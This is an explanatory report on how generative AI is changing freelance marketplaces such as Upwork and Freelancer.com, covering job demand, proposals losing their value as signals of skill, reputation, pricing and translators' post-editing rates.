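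They agree more about skilled freelancers, who were less likely than others to move upmarket in the published version. These freelancers were also less likely to cut back their bidding or change fields. Yiu and colleagues found them more likely to mention AI in their profiles while staying in the same line of work. This makes sense, because a legal translator with fifteen years' experience has more to lose by starting again as a web designer. The most specialised freelancers may therefore stay longest in a field where demand is falling.

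A freelancer who bids on a $400 job instead of a $1,500 one may still be charging her usual rate, so none of this shows that freelancers are undercutting each other. Knowledge at Wharton mentions that some freelancers are lowering their rates, but gives no figure. The most direct accounts of falling prices come from freelancers themselves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, who describe clients expecting to pay less once a task takes less time.

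### Work moving between countries

If AI makes a translator in Manila harder to distinguish from one in Chicago, clients might send more work to countries where freelancers charge less. In the Upwork study that Wong describes, jobs and earnings fell for both native and non-native English speakers after ChatGPT's release, but fell less for non-native speakers. Non-native speakers' new contracts also had longer deadlines and bigger budgets, which doesn't suggest that they won work mainly by charging less.

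Native language is also a rough guide to location and price. A German software consultant is a non-native English speaker but may charge more than most Americans. Non-native speakers were probably already catching up before ChatGPT, as the test with an imaginary release date suggested, so some of the shift may continue the convergence in pay that Beerepoot and Lambregts saw on oDesk a decade earlier.

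Siddiq and Zhang recorded each freelancer's country, but they treat it as part of self-presentation and don't report whether contracts moved from richer countries to poorer ones. Their data could show whether this happened among established freelancers. Yiu and colleagues noticed extra foreign bidders in software soon after ChatGPT's release, but finding out whether those bidders won the work would require a sample that included newcomers.

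## Job applications, ratings and the difficulty of recognising skill

Specialists could lose pay if clients can no longer tell who is skilled, even in work where AI has not narrowed the skill gap. A good proposal used to help clients judge skill, because people who didn't know the work found it hard to write one.

### Why a good application used to mean something

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why employers might pay more to people with a qualification even if it taught them nothing useful. If the qualification is harder for less able people to get, only able people will think it worth the trouble, so employers can treat it as a signal of ability.

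A tailored proposal can work in the same way. Suppose the exporter's contract would bring the winner a profit of $400, and discussing the liability clause in a proposal raises the chance of winning by five percentage points. Discussing it is then worth $20 in expected profit. The legal translator needs ten minutes to do so, which costs her $7.50 at $45 an hour. The generalist would have to read about liability law for two hours, which costs $50 at $25 an hour. So the legal translator discusses the clause, the generalist sends a standard letter, and the exporter can tell them apart. With AI, each of them needs about a minute, so both discuss the clause and the exporter can no longer use it to tell them apart.

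### How specialists can lose pay without losing their advantage

In George Akerlof's 1970 theory of the "market for lemons" ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car), owners of good used cars won't sell them for the price of an average one. Specialists could leave a freelance marketplace for the same reason.

In this invented example, AI hasn't changed any translator's skill, each group is equally large, and clients pay whatever they expect the work to be worth:

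| | What the work is worth to a client | Lowest price the translator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Top specialists | $1,000 | $750 |
| Ordinary specialists | $700 | $520 |
| Generalists | $400 | $250 |

Clients who recognise skill pay top specialists $1,000, ordinary specialists $700 and generalists $400. Clients who don't recognise it will offer everyone the average, $700. The top specialists refuse and leave, which lowers the average to $550. The ordinary specialists accept $550, although it is $150 less than they used to earn, and the generalists get $150 more than they used to.

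The price then stops falling unless the mix of applicants changes. If AI allows twice as many generalists to apply, the average drops to $500, the ordinary specialists leave too, and the price ends up at $400.

The departures depend on better translators having better alternatives. If the top specialists were willing to work for $500, everyone would stay at a price of $700. The top specialists would still earn $300 less than before, but there would be no spiral.

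### What clients paid for a tailored proposal

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether proposals on Freelancer.com had worked as signals. They studied the 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had read the details of the post and understood the goal. The other four covered general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal got no points for it if the freelancer had copied almost all of the text from another application. The final score ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as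 two human readers' scores matched each other.

Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the post and applying. The same freelancer's proposals scored higher when he or she spent longer on them. Freelancers with higher-scoring proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, partly because they had made more effort. Clients couldn't see the effort, but they paid more for proposals that showed signs of it, and paid no detectable premium for proposals' general qualities.

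| | Before ChatGPT | Late March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Each dollar value is the cut in a freelancer's bid that would raise demand as much as an improvement of one standard deviation. Reputation here is a score that Freelancer.com calculates mainly from past work and reviews and uses to rank applicants.

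Proposals written with the marketplace's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, and those that took longer to write scored lower. Freelancers who made more effort still tended to do better work, but the score no longer predicted who would finish with a five-star rating. Clients therefore had good reason to give the score less weight.

Galdin and Silbert found the same change in the link between effort and tailoring when they used simpler measures that don't rely on a language model, which might score AI-written text too highly.

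When proposals became less informative, clients relied more on reputation. The weight they gave to price hardly changed, so they did not simply start choosing the cheapest applicant.

### A simulated market without the signal

Many things changed after ChatGPT's release, so Galdin and Silbert built a model to isolate the effect of losing the signal. In the model, freelancers choose a price and how much effort to put into each proposal, and more able freelancers find that effort easier. They used actual bids and application times to estimate each freelancer's ability and cost of doing the job. They then simulated the pre-ChatGPT market with proposals that gave clients no information.

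| | Change without the signal |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of freelancers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5% (from $108 to $103) |
| Chance that a serious job post leads to a hire | −1.5% |
| Freelancers' total benefit from the market | −4% |
| Clients' total benefit from the market | Up by less than 1% |

The most able freelancers lose so much work because their profiles don't reveal their ability. Reputation, country and speed of response explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Clients hire worse freelancers on average, but they also pay less, so they end up about as well off as before.

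More able freelancers tended to have higher costs, as in Akerlof's theory, but the correlation was only 0.19, so most of them could afford to compete at the lower price. The chance of being hired fell most, by 24%, for freelancers in the top fifth for both ability and cost.

The study's simulation compares two settled markets, and pay is 5% lower in the second, but nothing in the model makes it keep falling. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article on the study, therefore goes too far in describing the result as a race to the bottom. The simulation also removes the signal from proposals completely, whereas clients in 2024 still valued a better proposal more than half as much as they used to.

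In another respect the simulation may be too mild, because it keeps the old number of applicants. In the real data, average applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and the share of applicants who had never won a job on the site rose from 71% to 84%. If the newcomers are less skilled, this influx resembles the one that drove out the ordinary specialists in the translation example.

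Actual winning bids fell from an average of $113 to $108, also about 5%. This figure doesn't adjust for changes in the jobs or the applicants, so the match with the simulation may be a coincidence.

The researchers inferred "ability" from how people applied, so a skilled programmer who writes careless proposals would count as less able. Clients may also have more reason to check applicants' ability for a legal contract than for a $150 coding job.

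### Clients turned to reputation

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye studied an AI tool, introduced by Freelancer.com in April 2023, that writes a tailored cover letter with one click. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare people with and without access. Their data cover 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023.

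Using the tool made a letter more similar to the job post by 1.3 standard deviations. Freelancers who used to write the most generic letters improved the most. Access to the tool also seemed to raise the chance that a client would contact the freelancer by about 5%, but this estimate was not robust.

After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and hearing from the client weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, though some of those may have come from ChatGPT. Freelancers who still wrote careful letters by hand therefore probably lost much of the benefit too. Clients who had hired before the launch gave tailoring 51% less weight, compared with 29% less for those who hadn't.

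The link between a freelancer's reputation and hearing from the client became 22% stronger, but Cui, Dias and Ye found no clear change in reputation's role in the client's final choice. In Siddiq and Zhang's Upwork data, reputation seems to have lost value in work exposed to AI.

The shares of jobs that clients filled and freelancers completed stayed about the same, as did average bids and winning bids. This suggests that clients had not begun choosing badly, since more jobs should then have gone wrong. Reputation may have been a good enough substitute, at least for the five months after the launch.

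Freelancers sent over three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of the click. Those who spent longer editing were more likely to win the job. An extra three minutes or so of editing was associated with an increase in the chance of winning equal to about two-thirds of the average success rate, though freelancers may have taken more care over jobs that suited them.

### When AI makes skill easier to recognise

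Marketplace data rarely show who had the skill. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) solved this problem with an experiment in 2023. They asked 343 people to write job applications or business pitches, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing estimated how likely each writer was to have real experience in the field. These evaluators knew whether each writer could use ChatGPT.

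ChatGPT made the pitches better but more alike. Evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%, and they were willing to pay 6% to 9% more for a costlier check, such as a background investigation. The increase in errors depends on the measure. Evaluators clearly became less certain, but the average squared gap between their estimates and the truth rose by only about 1%, which could be due to chance.

The evaluators were also poor judges to begin with, and AI can't remove much information from applications that contain little. Across all pitches, their answers imply that they gave real experts about a 47% chance of being experts and everyone else about 43%. By the squared measure, they would have done better to answer 50% every time.

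ChatGPT had the opposite effect for writers from countries where English isn't the main language. It improved experts' pitches more than non-experts', and evaluators became better at telling the two apart. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 7 without AI and a non-expert's 4. If AI adds one point to the expert's pitch and three to the non-expert's, the gap shrinks from three points to one. But if the expert writes poor English, and AI adds three points to her pitch and only one to the non-expert's, the gap grows to five.

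This helps to explain an apparently contrary result. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen newcomers to an online labour market received help with the writing in their résumés. According to the published version, the experiment involved nearly half a million jobseekers. Those who received help were 8% more likely to find work, and their wages were 10% higher. There was no evidence that employers were less satisfied with them.

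The tool corrected errors and made sentences clearer, but it did not generate text. Wiles and colleagues argue that clear writing helps employers see ability but is not itself a sign of ability. Fixing the grammar in a database expert's confusing résumé makes their expertise easier to recognise. An AI tool that writes a knowledgeable-sounding plan for a client's database, however, gives the same plan to applicants who couldn't carry it out.

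The benefit also depends on how many jobseekers have the tool. Those who had help were competing against others who didn't, so some of their gain may have come at the others' expense. If everyone gets the same help, nobody stands out, and employers may change how they read applications. An experiment on a few applicants can therefore show a benefit that disappears once the whole market adopts the tool.

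A better cover letter doesn't always help the individual applicant. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

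### Ratings and the first job

Clients have tended to lower their standards for giving high ratings, which limits how well a freelancer's past reviews can replace the cover letter, even though AI can't write those reviews. Filippas, Horton and Golden found in *Reputation Inflation* (2019) that the share of freelancers receiving a perfect five stars on one large online labour market rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

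Clients don't want to harm a freelancer or deal with an angry one, so they avoid giving bad ratings. As bad ratings become rarer, each one does more damage, which makes clients even less willing to give them. Of the clients who said privately that they would definitely not hire someone again, 28% still gave that person at least four stars in public.

Clients who can't spot the errors in an AI-assisted translation will still give it five stars, so a long record of difficult contracts is better evidence of a translator's skill than the ratings for those contracts.

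Relying on reputation also disadvantages anyone new to a marketplace, even a legal translator with fifteen years of experience. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, measured the value of a first review. She invited data-entry workers on oDesk, Upwork's forerunner, to apply for a ten-hour job, and randomly hired 952 of the 3,767 who asked for $3 an hour or less. The job roughly tripled inexperienced workers' earnings over the next two months.

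Workers' prospects improved because of the review. They didn't improve while other clients could see only that the workers had been hired, but did as soon as the ratings became public. Some reviews also described speed and accuracy in detail, which helped workers who had done well and hurt those who had done badly.

Pallais also found that, compared with the rest of the marketplace, employment rose and average wages fell in the kinds of work where she had hired the most people. Helping newcomers prove themselves can therefore make hiring more efficient while increasing the competition established freelancers face.

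Newcomers can also bid low to try to get their first review. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, sent 2,812 applications to 703 data-entry jobs from profiles they had created, bidding either the full budget or 80% of it. Low bids brought more replies and helped newcomers more than experienced freelancers. Clients evidently didn't take a newcomer's low price as a sign of bad work, though they might be warier when hiring a legal translator.

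Yet only 17% of real newcomers bid below the budget, partly because they feared that clients would think less of them. In a second experiment, the researchers told some newcomers that the employer would not judge their quality by their price. The share bidding below the budget rose from 5.5% to 20.5%. So some newcomers avoid undercutting because they mistakenly believe a low bid will make them look less skilled. If they all learned otherwise, rates could fall, and their advantage would shrink because they would be undercutting each other.

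### Tests, trials and saying what quality is worth

One possible solution is to test freelancers directly. Pallais describes oDesk's roughly 300 skills tests, each with 40 multiple-choice questions. A freelancer at home could now give such questions to a chatbot, so a useful test would need supervision or a live conversation. Clients may also give the results little weight. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier research in which small online certificates did little to help newcomers.

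Someone with a reputation can also vouch for the newcomer. On oDesk, established freelancers ran agencies that did this in return for a share of the newcomer's earnings. Newcomers who joined were more likely to get a first job and earned more from it, but the advantage disappeared once they had reviews of their own.

Charging freelancers more to apply would reduce the number of applications, but generalists and specialists would pay the same fee. By Spence's logic, the fee would do little to separate them unless clients could already recognise skill well enough to give specialists a better chance of winning the job.

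Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest, according to the Tuck School of Business. Suppose an exporter is hiring for a $700 translation, and half the applicants are specialists, whose work is worth $600 more to the exporter than the others'. Choosing at random gives a 50% chance of hiring a specialist. If the exporter pays two applicants $70 each to translate the same tenth of the contract and keeps the better one, the chance rises to 75%. The duplicated work costs $70, and the expected benefit is $150 (25% of $600).

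A trial works only if the exporter can tell which sample is better, or can pay another expert to judge. Comparing samples also takes time, which may not be worthwhile for a $100 job. But unlike a cover letter, a trial remains useful when applicants use AI, because it tests the work the client will get. Galdin also suggests that marketplaces highlight freelancers who have completed the most similar jobs, which would help experienced specialists but not newcomers. Galdin gives no experimental results for either idea.

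An experiment from before ChatGPT supports asking clients to say what kind of worker they want. In *Sorting through Cheap Talk*, Horton, Johari and Kircher (2024) had employers on a large online labour market state how much they were willing to pay for experience, but showed only some of these answers to jobseekers. Jobseekers who could see the answers directed their applications to employers who wanted someone like them and adjusted their bids accordingly, and measures of match quality improved.

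Employers have some reason to be honest about the level of experience they want. An exporter hiring a translator will attract higher bids by claiming to want top experience, but may put off specialist legal translators by asking for someone low-priced. AI can't easily undermine this sorting by writing better application letters, because much of it happens before anyone applies. But a general translator could still apply for the better-paid jobs, and the exporter would need some other evidence of skill to reject them.

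## What Upwork, Fiverr and OpenAI report from their own data

Clients on Upwork are spending more on each contract, whereas they should be spending less if they were simply moving to the cheapest freelancers. The most hopeful explanation is that the market is splitting, with AI taking over small, simple jobs while expert work holds or gains value. Upwork and OpenAI have records of contracts and chatbot conversations that outside researchers rarely see, but both companies also benefit if clients believe that AI and human experts should be used together.

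### The case for a split

For the third quarter of 2026, Upwork reported that the average contract was worth 9% more than a year earlier, a record. The number of contracts worth $100,000 or more rose 7%. Spending on what Upwork calls "AI-skilled talent" rose 55% to $112 million, about an eighth of everything clients spent.

In its Future Workforce Index, published that July, Upwork (2026) combined a survey of 2,400 skilled American workers with its own contract records. According to those records, freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. The changes over a year depended on the kind of AI work:

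| Kind of AI work | Amount of work | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI and creative production | 90% more contracts started | Down 13% per contract |
| Professional services in which experts use AI | Up 72% | Up 22% |
| More complex AI work in general | Not given | Up 45% |

This is roughly what Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise predicts when AI takes over the easier tasks.

The increase in very large contracts is probably the best evidence for a split, because it is a count that the loss of small jobs can't inflate, but it doesn't show what anyone earns per hour. Upwork (2025) announced that "high-value work" had grown 31% among large businesses, but that category is much broader. It includes any contract of at least $1,000, which is only slightly more than the legal translator's $900 job.

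The 22% rise in earnings from professional services is hard to interpret because Upwork doesn't specify whether it is per contract or in total. The number of contracts rose 72%. If earnings per contract rose 22%, freelancers in this group together earned more than twice as much as the year before. If total earnings rose 22%, the average contract paid 29% less. The 45% figure is also hard to interpret, since freelancers can earn more by working more hours.

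Upwork has legal reasons to give investors accurate totals, but it can choose which ones to emphasise. It also needs investors to believe that AI won't destroy its business, so its statements about losses from AI deserve more trust than its enthusiastic claims about gains.

### How an average can rise while every price falls

The loss of cheap jobs can raise the value of the average contract even if every price falls. In these invented figures, clients buy fewer small jobs than last year and pay less for every job:

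| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Small jobs | 100 at $200 | 70 at $180 |
| Large jobs | 100 at $2,000 | 100 at $1,900 |
| Total spending | $220,000 | $202,600 |
| Average per contract | $1,100 | $1,192 |

The average contract is worth 8% more, even though small jobs pay 10% less and large ones 5% less, because large jobs make up a greater share of contracts. Economists call this a composition effect. It means the marketplace could truthfully report record spending per contract in a year when every freelancer took a price cut.

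Upwork's figures are similar to this example, but they don't show how individual prices changed. Its results for the third quarter of 2025 imply that clients had spent about $4.0 billion over twelve months, an average of $1.0 billion a quarter. A year later, quarterly spending was $914 million, roughly 9% less. If the average contract was worth 9% more, the number of contracts fell by about 16%.

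The growing part of the market is also much smaller than the shrinking part. Spending on AI-skilled talent rose by about $40 million over the year, while spending on everyone else fell by roughly $125 million. Some of the $40 million may not be new spending. If a programmer adds AI to her list of skills and Upwork then counts everything she earns as AI-skilled work, that category grows even though her clients are buying the same work as before.

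Spending per client has the same weakness as spending per contract. An active client is anyone who has spent money in the previous 12 months, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Says AI Projects Drive Growth in Otherwise Sluggish Labor Market*. Combining its client numbers with those from Upwork (2025) and PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* gives approximate totals:

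| | Active clients | Yearly spending per client | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 855,000 | About $4,800 | $4.10 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 794,000 | $5,036 | $4.00 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 763,000 | $5,230 | $3.99 billion |

Spending per client on Upwork rose by 9%, but total spending fell by about 3% because there were 11% fewer clients. Upwork attributes the rise per client to deeper relationships with existing clients and a shift to more valuable work. If the clients who left were mostly small spenders, though, their departure would also have raised the average, and the remaining clients may have spent little more than before. The average alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

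The departures may have causes other than AI's ability to do the work. Upwork's finance chief, Erica Gessert, attributed the fall in 2025 to a focus on "high-value relationships". The company has also acknowledged that people now ask AI assistants for recommendations instead of using search engines, which disrupts one way clients have found Upwork. Freelancers can lose work through this change even if AI can't do that work.

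### What has happened to small jobs

Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, told investors that faster AI adoption had reduced client activity on contracts of $500 or less from late February 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). She also said that worries about war had slowed larger contracts. Barchart's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that she called AI's overall effect on the business "marginally a net headwind", though she expected it to turn positive. The admission is credible because it is not in Upwork's interest to tell shareholders that AI is taking its customers. But Upwork doesn't see what clients do after they leave, and some may have hired a cheaper freelancer elsewhere.

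Upwork had a language model classify the tasks on its platform to estimate how much more it could lose to AI. About 10% of spending went to tasks Upwork considered at risk, down from 11% a year earlier, according to index.vn's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. The other 90% went to new AI work or work that Upwork considers insulated from AI.

The drop from 11% to 10% in the share at risk doesn't necessarily mean the threat is easing, because the share also falls when AI eliminates vulnerable work. By the second quarter, Brown was saying that this work was eroding faster than the company had expected, PYMNTS reports.

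A tenth of spending can also represent far more than a tenth of jobs. If at-risk contracts average $200 and the rest average $2,000, the at-risk ones make up just over half of all contracts. Losing them would reduce Upwork's revenue only slightly, but it could leave many freelancers without work, especially those who rely on small jobs to get their first reviews.

At-risk work was worth only about $100 million to $110 million a quarter. Losing all of it wouldn't quite explain the fall of about $125 million in spending on freelancers outside the AI-skilled group. Some of the fall may be relabelling, and some may have nothing to do with AI. AI may also affect work Upwork calls insulated. A contract that needs a human translator may still go to a much cheaper one who uses a chatbot, and a classification of what AI can do by itself doesn't cover such cases.

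Entry-level job posts fell from nearly 15% of Upwork's total in 2024 to less than 9% in 2025, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). In the first half of 2026, the number of entry-level posts fell by 29.3%, compared with a 19.1% fall for all posts.

These figures support only half of the case for a split. Entry-level posts are such a small part of the total that posts for more experienced freelancers must also have fallen, by about 18%. That group includes both intermediate and expert jobs, so posts for experts may have done better. Clients also choose the label themselves, so some of the drop from 15% to 9% could come from clients asking for more experience for the same work. Still, the decline is some evidence against the idea that clients are rushing to hire cheap beginners with AI, as is the fall in posts for novices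 that Teutloff and colleagues found.

In 2025, job posts fell in 11 of Upwork's 12 main categories, including drops of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. 虎嗅网 takes these figures from Vollna, a data firm that analysed more than 2.2 million posts. The figures are year-on-year changes with no comparison group, unlike the academic estimates of lost demand, so they include the effects of everything else that happened to Upwork that year.

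*In-Demand Skills 2026*, by Upwork's own researchers (Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu, 2026), gives a much more positive account of the same year. It found that most of the ten skills with the highest freelance earnings in each field had stayed the same, and concluded that AI image and video tools had not reduced demand for illustration or video editing. A ranking can't establish that, because the ten skills would stay in the same order if spending on all of them fell by a fifth.

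The same report compares 109% growth in skills that mention AI with 23% growth in other skills. But those other skills were chosen because they were among the fastest growing in their fields, so the 23% doesn't describe ordinary freelance work. The figures also cover only American clients.

### Does AI work pay more?

The people who do AI work may have earned more than other freelancers anyway. Suppose programmers charge $60 an hour and writers $30, whether or not they use AI. If three-quarters of the people doing AI work are programmers, their average is $52.50. If 30% of the other freelancers are programmers, their average is $39. AI workers then earn 35% more, although AI hasn't changed anybody's rate. Experience could widen the gap further. Nearly half of AI-related IT and networking jobs on Upwork ask for an expert, according to 虎嗅网, and experts already charged more before AI.

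The OpenAI and Upwork study that found larger budgets for AI-related posts is more careful, because it compares posts for similar work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* summarises the study, which came out in November 2026 with data up to April. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), the hourly rates that clients offered were only 1.5% higher for AI-related work, measured at the midpoint of each client's range. Offered rates aren't the same as the earnings in Upwork's index, and a sought-after expert may negotiate a rate above the range. Still, the gap between 34% and 1.5% suggests that most of the premium comes from which jobs involve AI and who does them.

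Projects that involve AI seem to be bigger. Their fixed-price budgets were 52% larger, and freelancers logged about 41% more hours in the first 90 days of hourly contracts. If both differences applied to the same job, a $1,000 project of 20 hours would become a $1,520 project of about 28 hours, and hourly pay would rise from $50 to about $54. The two differences come from different contracts, as Makhana Mornings points out, so this only illustrates how a much larger budget can bring a small increase in hourly pay.

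A specialist who gets 41% more hours from each client spends less unpaid time on proposals, so she can earn more over a year without raising her rate. But the study doesn't show that adding AI to a job would make it longer, because clients with large projects may be more likely to want AI in them.

OpenAI and Upwork are also business partners. Upwork has an app inside ChatGPT and offers its freelancers AI training and certification through OpenAI. Both companies benefit if clients believe they need people to help them use AI. This makes the 1.5% figure more believable, because it does little to help sell AI training.

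Even the raw premium may be shrinking. Freelancers doing AI work earned over 40% more per hour than others in 2025, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), which also used Upwork's data. A fall to 34% could be due to more people learning to do this work, but Upwork may have changed how it defines AI work between the two reports.

A change in the mix of contracts can also make a market look worse than it is. Earnings per contract for generative AI and creative production fell by 13% while the number of contracts nearly doubled. This looks like clearer evidence of falling prices, but shorter jobs could also lower the average. Suppose clients bought 100 AI videos at $500 each last year. This year they buy another 100 at $500, and new clients buy 90 shorter ones at $363. The average drops by 13%, although nobody has cut a price. Total earnings in generative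 AI and creative production rose by about 65%, so freelancers shared a much larger sum, perhaps among many more people.

None of these comparisons captures the generalist who uses a chatbot for a $250 translation without saying so. Upwork identifies AI work by classifying jobs, so an ordinary translation job probably counts as work without AI even if the freelancer uses a chatbot. Such use may be very common. 虎嗅网 reports that 76% of freelancers on Fiverr already use AI tools, and argues that this is quickly reducing the advantage of knowing how to use them. If AI use is as common on Upwork, the 34% premium mostly reflects the difference between jobs that are about AI and other jobs, not between people who use AI and people who don't.

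### Workers who attempt a specialist's task themselves

Small jobs may also disappear because clients' own employees now do them. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an earlier OpenAI report in the same series, looked for signs of this in more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from American users. It used a language model to match each message to a task in a US government database of occupations, then compared that task with the sender's own occupation.

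| Type of task | Share of work messages |
|---|---|
| Common to many occupations, such as writing emails | 61.5% |
| Belonging to the user's own occupation | 21.8% |
| Belonging to another occupation | 16.8% |

Excluding messages about the common tasks, 43.5% of messages concerned another occupation's work. The share was 75% for designers and 56% for people in legal jobs. Marketing and engineering tasks came up most outside their own fields. Marketing tasks made up an average of 8.9% of messages from people in other fields, engineering tasks 7.4%, and design tasks only 1.7%.

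A small business might once have used a marketplace for many of these tasks, such as making an advert or fixing a website. Among people with typical levels of use, those in workspaces with two to five ChatGPT accounts devoted 18.9% of their messages to other occupations' tasks, compared with 16.3% for those in workspaces with more than 100. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small firms may have no specialist to ask. But the difference is small, and heavy users showed no steady pattern by workspace size.

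The 43.5% probably overstates how often people attempt work that needs expertise. The database links "communicate with government agencies" to legal work, for instance, so a customer service worker who drafts an email to a government office may count as doing a lawyer's job. The study also covers only eight broad occupations and has no separate group for translators or writers, who lost work in several of the marketplace studies.

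Chin and Richmond say they can't tell from their data whether anyone used ChatGPT's answer, how good it was, whether it saved time or whether a specialist checked it. They also can't tell whether the person would have done the task without ChatGPT. A marketer who asks ChatGPT about a broken web page may have fixed such pages for years, or may give up and hire a developer.

OpenAI's follow-up report, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), examines whether such attempts become habits. People who had used ChatGPT for a task from another occupation had a 23.6% chance of using it for that task again the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who hadn't, according to 财联社's *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report. In a group of about 6,200 workers, tasks from other occupations that they had already tried grew from 13.1% of their AI use in April 2026 to 25.9% in July.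 Part of that growth is automatic, because the list of tasks a person has tried can only get longer.

These users also tended to describe their situation and ask ChatGPT to do the work, instead of asking how to do it, which is closer to hiring someone than to learning a skill. But the messages aren't linked to what firms spend on freelancers, so they don't show whether a salesperson who now writes her own adverts with ChatGPT has replaced a freelancer, a colleague or nobody.

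## What freelancers say about prices, speed and skill

Contract records show what a client paid, but not the negotiation beforehand. Freelancers' accounts help explain how price cuts happen, though they give only one side of the negotiation and can't show how often it goes that way.

### "I can do this with AI, too"

In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Naim Bin Hasan reports what 30 Bangladeshi freelancers told him between May and August 2025. Nearly all worked in design, software, or marketing and writing, and 25 were students. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups.

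Of those 16, 11 thought the losses fell on other people, such as beginners, people doing simple banners and logos, or freelancers in other fields. One web developer thought that AI was very bad for designers and writers but that websites were still in high demand.

A marketer whom Hasan calls Israt Jahan says that when she asks clients why they have offered less than her price, they answer, "I can do this with AI, too." In the terms of the bargaining models, the client is claiming to have a better outside option. Clients don't have to prove this, and Jahan can safely test the claim only if she has other work to fall back on. Her price can therefore drop because of what clients believe about AI, even if they are wrong, and an exposure score can't measure that effect.

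Sajjad Hossain, a former designer, described something closer to a race to the bottom. Freelancers in his circle used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now charge $1 to $3. He mainly blamed inexperienced newcomers who underbid, and to a lesser extent template sites such as Canva, and AI. Upwork doesn't allow projects under $5, so studies that use its records probably miss many of these sales.

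Other clients reduce the job instead of arguing about the rate. According to one developer, clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer for the rest. That developer is hired for only part of the job, like a legal translator hired only to check the liability clause.

Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer adopts AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the work looks easier and its price falls. The interviews contain evidence of both AI adoption and price pressure, but they don't establish that one causes the other. No participant said that using AI had lowered their own prices, and only three described price pressure directly. Hasan found participants through personal contacts and Facebook groups, so the counts are weak evidence about Bangladeshi freelancers in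 general.

### When a six-hour job takes two hours

Suppose a web designer charges $20 an hour for a job that used to take six hours and now takes two. She also spends two unpaid hours per job on bidding and messages, which AI doesn't shorten.

| | Before AI | Same hourly rate | Same fixed price | Half the fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the job itself | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Client pays | $120 | $40 | $120 | $60 |
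| Earnings per hour on the job | $20 | $20 | $60 | $30 |
| Earnings per hour, including unpaid time | $15 | $10 | $30 | $15 |

If her hourly rate stays at $20, her earnings fall by a third, because unpaid time now fills half of her working week instead of a quarter. If she keeps the old fixed price, her earnings double. If that price then drops to $60, she earns the same as before, provided she can find twice as many jobs.

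A client who learns that a job now takes a freelancer two hours may think $40 is fair, since that is two hours at her usual rate. Basing the price on the faster working time leaves her worse off than before AI. The same pricing would be ruinous for logo designers. One designer in Hasan's study said that AI can make in 15 minutes what used to take three to five days, and nobody can raise an hourly rate enough to make up for that.

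A designer paid a fixed price has good reason not to mention how fast she works. Translators faced this choice earlier than most freelancers, because machine translation was already useful years before ChatGPT.

### What translators earn for correcting machines

Post-editing means correcting a machine's translation, usually for less than translating from scratch pays. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) analysed 176 responses from freelance translators in Belgium, collected in summer 2024. Translation agencies, which pass clients' orders on to freelancers, paid about €0.10 a word for translation and roughly 40% less for post-editing.

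A translator who translates 400 words an hour earns €40 at the full rate. To earn the same from post-editing at €0.06 a word, she has to correct 667 words an hour. That may be easy with a good draft and impossible with a bad one, and respondents complained that bad drafts often arrived without warning or extra pay. Only 21% of those who did post-editing for agencies were satisfied with the pay.

Agencies mostly pay for post-editing by the word, but most respondents would rather charge by the hour. The web designer's example shows that hourly pay gives the benefit of faster work to the client. But it also makes the agency pay for the time spent fixing a bad draft, which may matter more to a translator who can't predict how long the corrections will take.

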